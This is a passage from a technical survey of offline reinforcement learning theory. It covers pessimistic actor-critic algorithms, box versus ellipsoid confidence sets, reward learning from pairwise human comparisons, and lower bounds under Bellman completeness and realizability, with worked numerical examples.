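### The pessimistic actor-critic

Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the n^(−1/2) rate with PACLE, a polynomial-time algorithm. PACLE alternates between a critic, which evaluates the current policy pessimistically, and an actor, which improves it.

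The critic solves for the weights wₕ and for shifts ξₕ that minimise the predicted return at the initial state, subject to

wₕ = ŵₕ + ξₕ, ξₕᵀΛₕξₕ ≤ α² and ‖wₕ‖ ≤ 1 at every step,

where ŵₕ depends linearly on wₕ₊₁. This keeps the same candidates as before, apart from the limit on ‖wₕ‖. It is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently, with 2dH unknowns. The actor then adds ηwₕ to the softmax parameters at each step. Since the critic's function stays linear, the actor needs to store only d numbers per step.

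The proof treats the critic's function as the exact value of the current policy in a fictitious MDP, which has the true transitions but altered rewards. The rewards change from round to round. The softmax updates still do nearly as well on average as any fixed comparator across all these MDPs, and the critic's bounds carry the comparison back to the real one. If policy completeness holds exactly, the loss against any comparator is at most

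2α Σₕ √(φ̄ₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ̄ₕ) + 4H√(log|A|/T),

with high probability, where |A| is the number of actions and α is of order √d up to logarithms. The data may be adaptive, and the comparator need not be a softmax policy.

Making the last term small can take a lot of computation. Values in this result are at most 1, and with H = 10 and ten actions, reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 368,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a cone program. PEVI needs only H regressions in total.

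| | PEVI | Exhaustive search | Softmax updates with a quadratic program | PACLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Compliant trajectories | Independent transitions | Independent transitions | Adaptive transitions |
| Assumption | Linear MDP | Policy completeness | Policy completeness | Policy completeness, weights of length at most 1 |
| Loss, up to coverage, horizon and logarithms | d/√n | √(d/n) | (d/n)^(1/3) | √(d/n) |
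| Computation | H regressions | Every policy | T quadratic programs | T cone programs |

PACLE's limit on the length of the weight vector can cancel its √d advantage over PEVI. With 100 indicator features, each with weight 0.5, the vector has length 5. An analyst would have to divide all rewards by 5 to apply the theorem, which makes the guarantee 5 times larger in the original units. A weight vector of length √d cancels the whole advantage. The linear version of Bellman-consistent pessimism avoids this by restricting the range of the values directly, so its guarantee depends only logarithmically on the length of the weights.

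Zanette and colleagues also stress that the critic's lower bound holds only at the initial state. In the two-treatment example, the worst-case weights for giving everyone treatment 1 are (0.70, 0). These weights predict a value of 0.42 for type B, whose true value is 0.16. An analyst should therefore not treat the critic's value function as a lower bound for an individual patient.

For datasets of at least 2d³H³ transitions, their lower bound has the same form as the guarantee, which is √d times the sum of the norms of the mean features. Together, the two bounds close the gap of order dH between Jin and colleagues' upper and lower bounds. The better algorithm accounts for one factor of √d, and a harder set of test problems accounts for the rest.

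### Boxes instead of ellipsoids

The policy-level rules above use ellipsoids. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, ask whether another shape would do better. They study one-step problems with features fixed in advance and a known distribution of states. For each p ≥ 1, their set contains the weights θ with

‖Σ_D^(1/2)(θ − θ̂)‖ₚ ≤ ½d^(1/p)√(8 log(d/δ)/n),

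where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate and ‖x‖ₚ = (Σᵢ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 2, the set is an ellipsoid and the rule is Bellman-consistent pessimism. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest coordinate, so the set is a box in the rescaled coordinates. The loss is at most

d^(1/p)√(8 log(d/δ)/n) · ‖v‖_q, with v = Σ_D^(−1/2)φ̄ and 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where φ̄ is the optimal policy's mean feature vector.

The ellipsoid's guarantee is proportional to √d·‖v‖₂, and the box's to ‖v‖₁. Since ‖v‖₁ is never larger than √d·‖v‖₂, the box's guarantee is at least as good, up to logarithms. The ellipsoid has to be long enough to contain errors in all d coordinates together, so the worst case can be an error of that whole length in one coordinate, whereas the box limits each coordinate separately.

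Suppose a hospital has 100 patient groups and two treatments, with one indicator feature for each group-treatment pair, so d = 200. Each pair accounts for 1/200 of the records. The table gives the guarantees in units of 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rule | All groups equally common | Only one group arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, separate weights for each state (PEVI with multiplier √d) | 200 | 200 |
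| Ellipsoid, one weight vector per policy | 20 | 200 |
| Box, one weight vector per policy | 14 | 14 |

With indicator features, the box gives the pointwise rule for tables, which penalises each treatment in each group by a multiple of 1/√N. The worst corner of the box lowers every coordinate at once, so nothing cancels. The box rule is still policy-level, because it averages the features first and then finds one worst weight vector, so its success here doesn't favour pointwise pessimism. In the two-treatment example, the uncertain second weight would cancel for the box just as it does for the ellipsoid. PEVI instead picks a separate vector from the ellipsoid for each state. The gain from the first row to the second comes from sharing one vector, and the gain from the second to the third comes from a better shape.

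The lower bounds support the box as well. For each q, Li and colleagues consider all problems with ‖v‖_q at most some limit. They show that when the limit and the dataset are large enough, the rule with the matching p has the best possible worst-case loss, up to logarithmic factors. The box achieves this for every q at once, whereas the ellipsoid's loss is larger by a factor of √d on some problems with small ‖v‖₁, so it can need d times as many samples. Li and colleagues also point out that the lower bound of Zanette and colleagues covers only one level of difficulty, so it does not show how the loss must grow with ‖v‖₂.

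The box's advantage depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the features leaves ‖v‖₂ unchanged but can change ‖v‖₁ by a factor of up to √d. In a simulation with 100 features, ‖v‖₁ was far below √d·‖v‖₂ when the reward depended on a single axis, and about equal to it after a random rotation. The case for the box is strong with indicator features because their axes are an obviously right choice, but features from a neural network have no such axes.

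The narrow box also requires features that do not depend on the noise. The ward trial showed that adaptive data can make even a single direction much more uncertain than its elliptical norm suggests. The result covers only one-step problems, and Li and colleagues leave longer horizons to future work, suggesting a modified PACLE as one approach. For a hospital whose mix of patients may change, PEVI has an advantage over both policy-level rules because its guarantee holds for any distribution of initial states.

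### Rewards learned from comparisons

Policy-level bounds are also useful when the data contain no rewards at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case where the reward is θᵀφ(s,a) for a known φ. A person prefers response a₁ to a₀ with probability

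1/(1 + exp(−θᵀ(φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₀)))).

Only the difference between the two feature vectors affects the choice, so the covariance matrix is the sum of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the comparisons. If a feature has the same value for both responses in every pair, the comparisons provide no information about its weight, however many there are. For comparisons of whole trajectories, each feature vector is the sum of the features along a trajectory.

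The maximum likelihood estimate of θ has an error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) in the norm defined by this matrix, when the matrix is averaged over n comparisons. Under a coverage condition, a pessimistic policy based on this estimate has a loss of the same order. But Zhu and colleagues show that on some problems that satisfy the same condition, the greedy policy's expected loss stays at 0.1 or more for every n above 1.

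Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and people compare A with B 400 times and A with C once. C beats A with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate ranks C above A, and the greedy policy chooses C. The greedy policy's expected loss is therefore at least 1/(1 + e), and more comparisons of A with B would not reduce this bound.

A pessimistic learner must bound rewards relative to a reference, because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. If the reference is A, any valid lower bound on C's advantage is at most −1 and any valid lower bound on B's is at most −0.5, so the learner chooses A. But if the reference is C, every bound depends on the single comparison of A with C. If the analyst knows that rewards differ by at most 2, then any β above 2 makes the bounds for A and B negative, and the learner always keeps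 C. A good reference is one that many comparisons link to the good responses, such as the average of the responses people compared.

For problems with several steps, *OPRIDE* (2026) builds on Bellman-consistent pessimism to learn from preferences. Bellman-consistent pessimism takes a reward function as an input, so its set of plausible value functions reflects uncertainty about the transitions but not about the learned reward. Uncertainty about the reward has to be accounted for separately.

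When a dataset contains numerical ratings, the analyst can fit either the ratings or the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods when each rating includes an unknown offset that depends only on the prompt. For example, if long answers mostly appear on hard prompts with low ratings, a model fitted to the ratings may learn a negative weight for length. Taking differences within a prompt removes the offset, but it can also remove much of the information. If two answers differ by 0.1 in some feature, their comparison adds only 0.01 to the covariance matrix, so 100 such pairs count as much as one pair that differs by 1. For linear models, neither method is always better.

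Lee and colleagues use their error bounds to bound the loss of both greedy and pessimistic choice. Their result for greedy choice is consistent with the greedy policy's failure above, because greedy choice needs records that cover every response it might pick, and a single comparison of A with C is not enough.

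## Bellman completeness, exact and approximate

PEVI's guarantee assumes a linear MDP, and the policy-level rules assume policy completeness. Fitted value iteration needs only linear Bellman completeness when the data cover every feature direction. When the data cover only a comparator policy, a learner can still succeed under linear Bellman completeness, but not by subtracting a penalty from each value. Small departures from completeness also weaken the guarantee more in this case.

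### From linear MDPs to realizability

| Assumption | What must be linear in φ |
|---|---|
| Linear MDP | The backup of every function of the next state |
| Policy completeness for all policies | The backup of every linear function under every policy |
| Linear Bellman completeness | The greedy backup of every linear function |
| All-policy realizability | Every policy's value function |
| Realizability of Q⋆ | The optimal value function |

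A linear MDP satisfies all the other assumptions. Policy completeness for all policies implies linear Bellman completeness, because those policies include the greedy one. It also implies all-policy realizability, by induction from the last step. Linear Bellman completeness and all-policy realizability each imply that Q⋆ is linear, but neither implies the other.

Some two-step examples show how the assumptions differ. The two actions at step 1 give zero reward and have the same one-dimensional feature, 1, so a linear function must assign them the same value. At step 2, the reward is the first coordinate of the feature vector and may be negative. An assumption then holds if each function it concerns has the same expected value after either action.

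| Features available after action 1 | Features available after action 2 | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with 1 or one with −1, equally likely | The same two states, equally likely | Linear MDP | None |
| One state with 0 | One state with 1 or one with −1, equally likely | Policy completeness for all policies | Linear MDP |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | Linear Bellman completeness | Policy completeness, all-policy realizability |
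| (1, 0) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | All-policy realizability | Linear Bellman completeness |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | Realizability of Q⋆ | All the others |

The third row adds rewards to an example from Golowich and Moitra. For any weight w, the best available value is |w| after either action, so greedy backups are linear. But a policy that always takes the second option at step 2 earns 0 after action 1 and 1 after action 2. In the fourth row, every policy earns 1, so every value function is linear. But the weights (0, 1) give a greedy value of 0 after action 1 and 1 after action 2.

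If we delete the second coordinate in the fourth row, the only linear functions left at step 2 are constants, and completeness holds. Adding a feature can therefore break completeness, as *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) points out, because the backups of the added functions must also be linear. But adding features can only make realizability easier to satisfy.

The terminology is a trap here. Some papers use "linear Bellman completeness" for policy completeness with linear functions, which is a different assumption.

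### Why PEVI needs the strongest assumption

PEVI's regression targets contain a linear function minus the penalty β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is not linear in φ. In the second row of the table, Λ = 25 at step 2 and β = 1, so the penalty is 0 at the state with feature 0 and 0.2 at the other two. The expected value of any linear function is 0 after either first action. Subtracting the penalty leaves this value at 0 after action 1 but lowers it to −0.2 after action 2, and no linear function at step 1 can match both values.

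Truncation causes the same problem. If the estimate at step 2 is the feature itself, setting negative values to 0 gives an expected value of 0 after action 1 and ½ after action 2. Golowich and Moitra identify both penalties and truncation as obstacles to extending PEVI.

The shape of the penalty depends on the data, so the simplest way to guarantee linear backups is to require them for every function of the next state. This condition is equivalent to a linear MDP. Backing up the zero function shows that the rewards are linear in the features, and backing up the indicator of a single state s′ then shows that the probability of reaching s′ is linear too. The paper that introduced linear MDPs showed the converse, that a linear MDP has linear backups for every function of the next state.

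Policy completeness for all policies is nearly as strong. Consider two policies that differ only in state s′, where one takes action a₁ and the other a₂. The difference between their backups of a linear function with weights w is

P(s′|s,a) · (φ(s′,a₁) − φ(s′,a₂))ᵀw.

Both backups are linear in φ(s,a), so their difference is too. If the two actions have different features, some w makes the second factor nonzero, so P(s′|s,a) must also be linear in φ(s,a). Therefore, if every state has at least two distinct feature vectors, policy completeness for all policies is equivalent to the MDP being linear. Golowich and Moitra take this result from Jin, Wang and colleagues. The second row of the table is an exception only because each of its final states has a single action.

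Online algorithms that add an uncertainty bonus instead of subtracting a penalty have the same problem. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) notes that standard bonuses, such as quadratic functions of the features, do not stay linear under Bellman backups.

The obstacle matters less when the data cover every direction, because the penalties and the nonlinearity they introduce then shrink like 1/√K. With single-policy coverage, the penalty stays large in directions the data don't cover, no matter how many records there are in other directions.

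### Evaluating greedy policies

Policy-level pessimism avoids the square root because all its candidate value functions are linear. But it evaluates policies, so it needs policy completeness for some useful class of them. The softmax policies used earlier do not satisfy this condition. In the third row of the table, for example, the softmax policy with weight 1 has a mean feature of 0.58 after action 1 and 0.87 after action 2. These means differ because the second state offers the feature 1 twice, and softmax gives each copy its own share of the probability.

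Golowich and Moitra found that linear Bellman completeness implies policy completeness for linear policies, which are those greedy for some linear function. This goes beyond the definition of Bellman completeness, which covers only the backup of a function under its own greedy policy. Policy-level pessimism requires backing up one function under the greedy policy of another.

The proof differentiates the greedy value. Let π_θ be the greedy policy for weights θ, and let V_θ(s′) = maxₐ′ φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ. Completeness makes the expected value of V_θ(s′) linear in φ(s,a) for every θ. If θ moves slightly in a direction w and the greedy action does not switch, V_θ(s′) changes at the rate φ(s′,π_θ)ᵀw. The expectation of that rate is a limit of scaled differences between functions that are linear in φ(s,a), so it is also linear in φ(s,a). Adding the linear reward gives the backup of w under π_θ.

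The derivative may not exist where actions tie. Golowich and Moitra break ties by adding random noise to θ and letting the noise shrink to zero.

### A small error that reverses the action

In practice, greedy backups will be only approximately linear. The inherent Bellman error ε measures the largest discrepancy, over linear functions with values between −1 and 1. (Golowich and Moitra define ε as twice the distance to the nearest linear function, which affects only constants.)

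The argument from derivatives can fail completely when ε is positive, because a function can be tiny everywhere and still have a steep slope. A construction with two states shows the consequence. At step 2, the learner arrives in X or X′, where the two actions have these features:

| | State X | State X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | (1, 0.995) | (1, 1.005) |
| Action 1 | (−1, 1.005) | (−1, 0.995) |

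For weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the greedy value is θ₂ + |θ₁ − 0.005θ₂| in X and θ₂ + |θ₁ + 0.005θ₂| in X′. These values differ by at most 0.01|θ₂|. Two earlier state-action pairs with the same features can therefore lead one to X and the other to X′, with ε no larger than 0.01.

The greedy actions can still be opposite. For θ = (0, 1), the greedy policy takes action 1 in X and action 0 in X′, so the first coordinate of its feature vector jumps from −1 to 1.

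Suppose all the records at step 2 have features parallel to (0, 1). The data then determine that the second reward weight is 1, but the first could be 1 or −1. A policy that flips a coin between the actions has mean features (0, 1) in either state, so the data cover it and its reward is 1. The greedy policy for the known weight gains 0.005 in the second coordinate, but its reward also depends on the unknown first weight. If the learner arrives in X and the first weight is 1, the greedy policy's reward is −1 + 1.005 = 0.005, which is 0.995 less than the coin flip's.

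A policy-level calculation can miss this risk. If X and X′ were equally likely, the greedy policy would also have a mean first coordinate of zero, and its return would look well determined. But with an inherent Bellman error of 0.01, the records are consistent with an environment in which the learner always arrives in X.

### Perturbed linear policies

Golowich and Moitra remedy this by randomising the policy. A perturbed linear policy draws weights from a normal distribution with mean θ and covariance σ²I, then takes the greedy action for those weights. In the two-state example with θ = (0, 1) and σ = 0.1, it chooses action 0 with probability 0.48 in X and 0.52 in X′. This reduces the difference in the mean first coordinate between the states from 2 to 0.08, but also lowers the second coordinate by about 0.005.

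In the general proof, the noise smooths the greedy value function before it is differentiated. Averaging over a Gaussian turns any function of size at most ε into one whose slope is at most about ε√d/σ. The proof picks up to d reference state-action pairs such that every feature vector is a combination of theirs with coefficients between −1 and 1. The expected greedy values obey the same combination up to an error of (d + 1)ε. After smoothing and differentiating, the error in the next step's mean features is at most of order

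d^(3/2)(√d + 1/σ)ε,

ignoring logarithms. So for perturbed linear policies, policy completeness holds approximately. Softmax policies also randomise, but the third row of the table shows that they can violate policy completeness by a constant amount even when ε = 0. A perturbed linear policy is unaffected by the duplicate action there. It takes an action with feature 1 whenever the drawn weight is positive, so with θ = σ = 1 its mean feature is 0.68 after either first action.

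Increasing the noise level σ reduces the closure error, which is proportional to ε/σ, but makes the policy less greedy, which adds an error proportional to σ. Setting σ = √ε makes both errors of order √ε.

### A guarantee under single-policy coverage

The algorithm follows the pessimistic actor-critic method but uses perturbed linear policies instead of softmax ones. In each round, the actor sums the critic's weight vectors from all earlier rounds and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. This is a version of "follow the perturbed leader", a standard method for making repeated choices when rewards change.

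Let n be the number of transitions, and let B be the largest length of a weight vector whose function stays between −1 and 1. The coverage of a comparator π is

C_mean = √n · Σₕ √(φ̄ₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ̄ₕ),

where φ̄ₕ is its mean feature vector. If ε is below a small constant times 1/(B²H²d³), the loss against every comparator is, with high probability, at most of order

BH · (d^(3/2)√ε log(1/ε) + d√(log(n)/n)) · (H + C_mean),

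plus an optimisation error that the analyst can choose. (The second logarithm also contains the other parameters.) Even for ε = 0, this was the first guarantee for linear Bellman completeness under single-policy coverage.

The factor d in the second term can be tightened to √d by adding two logarithmic terms that the published proof multiplies. The guarantee for the earlier actor-critic method also has a factor of √d.

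The running time is polynomial but long. With ten indicator features, H = 10 and an optimisation error of 0.1, the published settings require about 20 million rounds. Each round solves a convex program and estimates the policy's mean features at every recorded next state by drawing the noise more than 2n times. Online learning under the same assumption seems harder in a different way, since all the efficient algorithms listed in *Frozen Policy Iteration* need extra conditions, such as deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions, or an assumption that the environment is easy to explore.

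The guarantee measures coverage by features, which matters because linear Bellman completeness allows an action to lead to any one of infinitely many states with identical features. No data distribution has a bounded density ratio for every such environment, so methods that assume a bounded ratio cannot cover the whole class. But because these states share the same features, the learner can learn about all of them from one record of any of them.

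### Why the square root stays

For ε = 0.01, the loss is of order √ε = 0.1 before factors in d and H, while a linear dependence would give 0.01. More data cannot remove this term, and Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can improve on the square-root dependence in general.

In the two-state example alone, a coin flip solves the problem at almost no cost. The lower bound adds states where randomising is expensive. There are 1/√ε levels, and level ℓ has two kinds of state:

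- One kind offers features (1, ℓε) and (−1, −ℓε).
- The mirrored kind offers (1, −ℓε) and (−1, ℓε).

With ε = 0.01, the second coordinates range from 0.01 at level 1 to 0.10 at level 10. The second reward weight is known and positive, while the first may have either sign. If both kinds are equally likely, a policy that is greedy for the known weight has mean features (0, ℓε), because the first coordinates cancel. The comparator reaches separate states where one action has features (0, ℓε), so it earns the same reward without cancellation. The data do not identify which first action leads to those safe states.

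At level 0, the two kinds of state would be identical, so no policy could treat them differently. A learner that randomises even at the high levels loses a constant fraction of a reward of order √ε. If it is instead greedy there, its action probabilities must change by a constant amount in total between level 0 and the top.

There is an environment in which that change causes a loss. Wherever the probabilities change, this environment replaces states of one kind with the states one level lower. Each replacement alters the features by only ε, but the first coordinates no longer cancel. Each level has probability about √ε, so a total change of constant size leaves a mean first coordinate of order √ε. The unknown reward weight can have whichever sign makes this a loss. The construction needs only d = H = 2 and four actions, and the comparator's C_mean is about 4.2.

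The two theorems establish the exponent of ε but leave the size of the loss largely undetermined. For ε = 0.01, the constants in the lower bound give a loss of less than 0.0003. In the same example, the √ε term in the upper bound is about 23 if its unspecified constant is set to 1, although no policy can lose more than about 1.5. The term falls to 1 when ε is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

### Where the dependence is linear

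If the data cover every direction, value iteration loses at most ε times a polynomial in d and H. In the two-state example, such data would reveal the first reward weight. The best action would then be the same in X and X′, and the small difference in features would raise or lower its value by only 0.005. Online learners can also keep the loss linear in ε, because they can collect the data they lack.

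The square root is also specific to greedy completeness. When policy completeness holds up to an error of ε for the policies an algorithm uses, the loss is linear in ε offline as well. The bound for Bellman-consistent pessimism contains the square root of a mean squared approximation error, so it is still linear in the root-mean-square error. The known exponential lower bounds for realizability alone do not show how the loss scales with ε, because they use problems where ε is a constant.

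The lower bound does not compare the learner with the optimal policy, which would exploit the first reward weight. The data contain no information about that weight. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be linear in ε when the data cover the optimal policy and the learner has to compete only with that policy.

### Four functions that are closed but not sufficient

Completeness and single-policy coverage are enough for linear functions with ε = 0, but not for general function classes. Liu and colleagues' small-value-gap example uses a class of only four functions that contains Q⋆ and is closed under greedy backups, yet a learner may need an arbitrarily large dataset.

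Call the two first actions u and v, and the two possible final states A and B. The first action with the higher mean reward (½ + Δ instead of ½) leads to B, and the other leads to A. Of the three final actions, x, y and z, the data contain only z. The final rewards follow one of two patterns, f₃ or g₃:

| Final state and pattern | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, f₃ | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| A, g₃ | −2 | 1 | 0 |
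| B, f₃ | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| B, g₃ | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Every function in the class assigns the value 1 to all intermediate states. At the first state, f₁ assigns 3/2 to u and 3/2 + Δ to v, and g₁ swaps these two values. The four functions are the combinations of f₁ or g₁ with f₃ or g₃.

The class is closed under Bellman backups. The largest entry in every row of the table is 1, so the greedy backup of f₃ or g₃ is 1 at every intermediate state, as the class requires. Backing up that constant gives the first reward plus 1, which is f₁ or g₁. Q⋆ is always one of the four functions.

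The learner should take z at the end, so it needs to find which first action leads to B. It can do this by detecting the difference in first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or by seeing the same intermediate state in two separate transitions, which takes about √S records.

Suppose there are 100 million intermediate states, Δ = 0.001, and the learner has 1,000 transitions from each of the three steps. The bounds in the proof then imply that every algorithm has an average loss of at least 0.37, compared with 0.50 for guessing. If Δ = 0, the rewards do not help, and the required number of records grows without limit as states are added.

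Complete trajectories would solve this version, since each shows both the first action and the final state. Liu and colleagues therefore add more intermediate steps. At each step, a coin flip determines whether the behaviour policy stays in the current group of states or moves to a random state from either group. A trajectory shows where its first action leads only if every flip results in staying, so the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with H, unless √S or 1/Δ² is smaller. In this construction, the density ratio for the optimal policy is at most 4.

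### Why linear functions escape

The two results are compatible because a set of four functions can be closed under the Bellman backup even when its linear span is not. The sum f₃ + g₃ is a counterexample to closure of the span. At A it assigns −1 to x, −1 to y and 0 to z, so its greedy value is 0. At B it assigns them −2, −2 and 2, so its greedy value is 2. Its backup is therefore 0 at intermediate states that lead to A and 2 at those that lead to B. Every function in the span is constant across the intermediate states, so the backup is outside the span.

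Completeness for linear functions would require intermediate features that can represent this difference. But such features would help a learner tell the two groups apart. It could learn which features lead to B from records of the intermediate step, and which action leads to those features from records of first actions. An analyst could instead give every intermediate state its own indicator, but then both d and the data requirement would be as large as the number of states.

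The same contrast appears in the proof for linear policies. Completeness holds there for a continuum of weights, so one can differentiate the greedy value with respect to the weights and learn how to evaluate other policies. This does not work with four isolated functions, because there is no continuum over which to differentiate.

### Estimation and decision

Liu and colleagues draw a general lesson from this example, namely that estimating Q⋆ well and choosing a good policy are separate problems. The data leave a set of candidates for Q⋆, and each environment whose optimal values match a candidate remains possible. Their bound on the loss has the form

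D_γ + γE,

where γ > 0 is a parameter of the algorithm. The estimation error E is the largest squared average Bellman error of any candidate along the true optimal policy. The decision complexity D_γ is the worst-case loss of the best randomised policy over the possible environments, after a deduction for each environment. The deduction is γ times the largest such squared error in that environment, measured along its own optimal policy. This reduces the influence of environments whose best policies the data barely cover.

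In the four-function example, the estimation error is at most Δ², or one millionth for Δ = 0.001, but the decision complexity is at least ½ − γΔ². The learner estimates Q⋆ almost perfectly along the optimal path but cannot determine which first action to take.

The split also exposes a weakness in one common form of pessimism, which selects the candidate with the lowest optimal value and follows its greedy policy. Suppose there is one decision and two candidates remain:

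| Candidate | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The second candidate has the lower optimal value, so this rule chooses y and loses 1 if the first candidate is correct. Choosing the action with the best worst case gives x, which loses at most 0.02. With several steps, a set of candidates for Q⋆ does not directly give the return of an arbitrary policy, so some earlier methods minimise the optimal value instead. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues works with the possible environments, in which every policy has a return, but they give no efficient way to search them for general classes.

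Several conditions limit the decision complexity. One is a value gap: if every suboptimal action is worse by at least Δ, the best choice of γ gives a loss of at most 2H√E/Δ. In the four-function example, √E can be as large as Δ, so the bound can be as large as 2H, which is uninformative until more data reduce E. Other sufficient conditions are a curved set of available features, which makes the optimal action unique even when actions are continuous, and a reward for staying close to a reference policy. Controlling the estimation error requires a separate condition, such as completeness or a known class that contains the optimal policy's density ratio.

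A value gap helps only when the comparator is optimal. Liu and colleagues change the mean first rewards to 0.6 for u and 0.5 for v, regardless of which action leads to B. The learner can easily detect this difference but can no longer use it to tell which action leads to B. If v does, the comparator that takes v and then z earns 1.5, and the data cover it. The optimal policy earns 1.6 by taking u and then an unrecorded action. A learner that takes u and then z earns only 0.6. With linear functions and exact completeness, the guarantee of Golowich and Moitra applies to any comparator the data cover, optimal or not.

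## Realizability without completeness: small penalties, wrong values

Completeness concerns the backups of all linear functions, including many that are not the value function of any policy. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved that without completeness, evaluating a single policy can take a number of records exponential in the horizon, even if every policy's value function is linear and the data cover the features as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression, by contrast, needs only a correct linear model and data in every feature direction.

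The result matters for pessimism because the elliptical norm depends only on the features in the data. In this example every norm is tiny, but the estimated value can be off by more than the largest possible return.

### A hub that multiplies values

Each of the H steps has m = d/2 ordinary states and one hub state. Action 1 leads from any state to the hub of the next step. Action 2 leads from ordinary state i to ordinary state i of the next step, and from the hub to the next step's hub. In the table, eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere.

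| State and action | Features | In the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state i, action 1 | eᵢ | Yes |
| Ordinary state i, action 2 | eₘ₊ᵢ | Yes |
| Hub, either action | (e₁ + … + eₘ)/√m | No |

The data contain every ordinary pair equally often, so the average of φφᵀ at each step is I/d. Its smallest eigenvalue is 1/d, and no data distribution could make it larger.

Ordinary states give zero reward until the last step, where the reward is +1 or −1 with a mean of r₀. The hub's rewards are chosen to make the value functions linear. Since the hub's features are the sum of the action-1 features divided by √m, its value has to be √m times the value of action 1 in an ordinary state. But action 1 leads to the next hub, so the hub's value must grow by a factor of √m with each step back from the end. At step h it is r₀m^((H−h+1)/2), and the hub's reward is the difference between its value at that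 step and its value at the next. All policies have the same value at the hub, and every state-action pair with action 2 has its own coordinate, so the value function of every policy is linear.

Suppose the episode starts at the hub. The hub's value is 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = m^(−H/2). The hub's rewards would show which case is true, but the data never include them. The only evidence is the mean reward in the last step's records.

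With d = 20 and H = 10, this mean is either 0 or 0.00001, so a reward of +1 has probability 0.5 or 0.500005. Telling the two apart with 90% reliability takes about 66 billion last-step records, although the environment has only 110 states.

For any algorithm, there is an MDP of this kind, with deterministic transitions, where the algorithm needs at least on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records to evaluate any policy to within a constant error with probability at least 0.9.

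### Ten regressions

In fitted-Q evaluation with the same d and H and a million records per step, the regression at step 10 estimates the hub's value with a standard error of √(d/K), or 0.0045. At step 9, every action-1 record has the same target, the estimated value of the next hub, so the regression assigns that number to all ten action-1 coordinates. The prediction at the hub is the sum of those coordinates divided by √10, which is √10 times the target. This step adds no new noise, but it makes the existing error about 3.2 times as large, and the same thing happens at every earlier step.

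| Step | Standard error at the hub | True value if r₀ = 0.00001 | Elliptical norm at the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.00003 | 0.0045 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.0003 | 0.0045 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.3 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 141 | 1 | 0.0045 |

The true value grows at the same rate as the error, so the relative error never improves. Wang and colleagues point out that least squares is unbiased here but has variance exponential in H. Their theorem implies that no other estimator can avoid the exponential dependence on H.

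Checking the fit would not reveal the problem, because before the last step the regression reproduces every action-1 target almost exactly. An estimate of 141 is one warning sign, since no return can exceed 10, but an algorithm that truncates its values hides it.

### Why the penalty is too small

When the average of φφᵀ is I/d, every feature vector of length at most 1 has an elliptical norm of at most √(d/K), so PEVI's penalty is small everywhere once K is large.

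A valid penalty has to cover the gap between the estimated and true backups of V̂. Suppose all mean rewards are zero and V̂ assigns the value v to the next hub. The true backup at the current hub is v, but the regression predicts √m·v, so the gap is (√m − 1)|v| regardless of the number of records. The elliptical norm measures how much noise can move a linear fit when the target is linear on average. Here the target is linear only for v = 0, the true value, and the data contain no records at the hub that would show the discrepancy.

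Wang and colleagues turn evaluation into a decision by adding an earlier choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and the hard environment. Suppose again that all mean rewards are zero, and let β = 5. Each penalty is then 0.022, or five standard errors of the last regression. PEVI's value for the hub at step 10 is about −0.02. The regressions also multiply this number by √10 at each step, until truncation stops it at the lowest possible return. The resulting lower bound is correct but useless. PEVI takes the certain 0.5, and would do so even if the hub were worth 1.

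The bound becomes wrong if we reverse the sign of the hub's features at step 1 only. The data stay the same, and the value functions are still linear because they are all zero. But the fitted value at step 1 becomes −√10 times the value at the next hub, which PEVI has pushed down to −9. The product is 28, which truncation reduces to 10. PEVI then has a "lower bound" of 10 on a value of 0, so it gives up the certain 0.5. With β = 5, it makes this mistake until there are about 4 trillion records per step.

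The much larger β from PEVI's theorem only postpones the failure, because it grows polynomially in d and H. For d = H = 20 and 100 trillion records per step, the formula with c = 1 would limit the loss to about 0.09, after allowing for rewards between −1 and 1. But distinguishing a hub worth 0 from one worth 1 would take on the order of 10²⁰ records. With only 100 trillion, any algorithm that chooses between the hub and the certain 0.5 has an expected loss of nearly 0.25 in one of the two cases.

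Policy-level pessimism fails more safely. Its candidate set still contains the policy's true value function, because the regression is correctly specified when its targets use the true values. The lower bound therefore remains valid, even with the reversed sign. However, the bound is no longer guaranteed to be close to the true value, because that part of the proof requires the backups of the other candidates to be linear.

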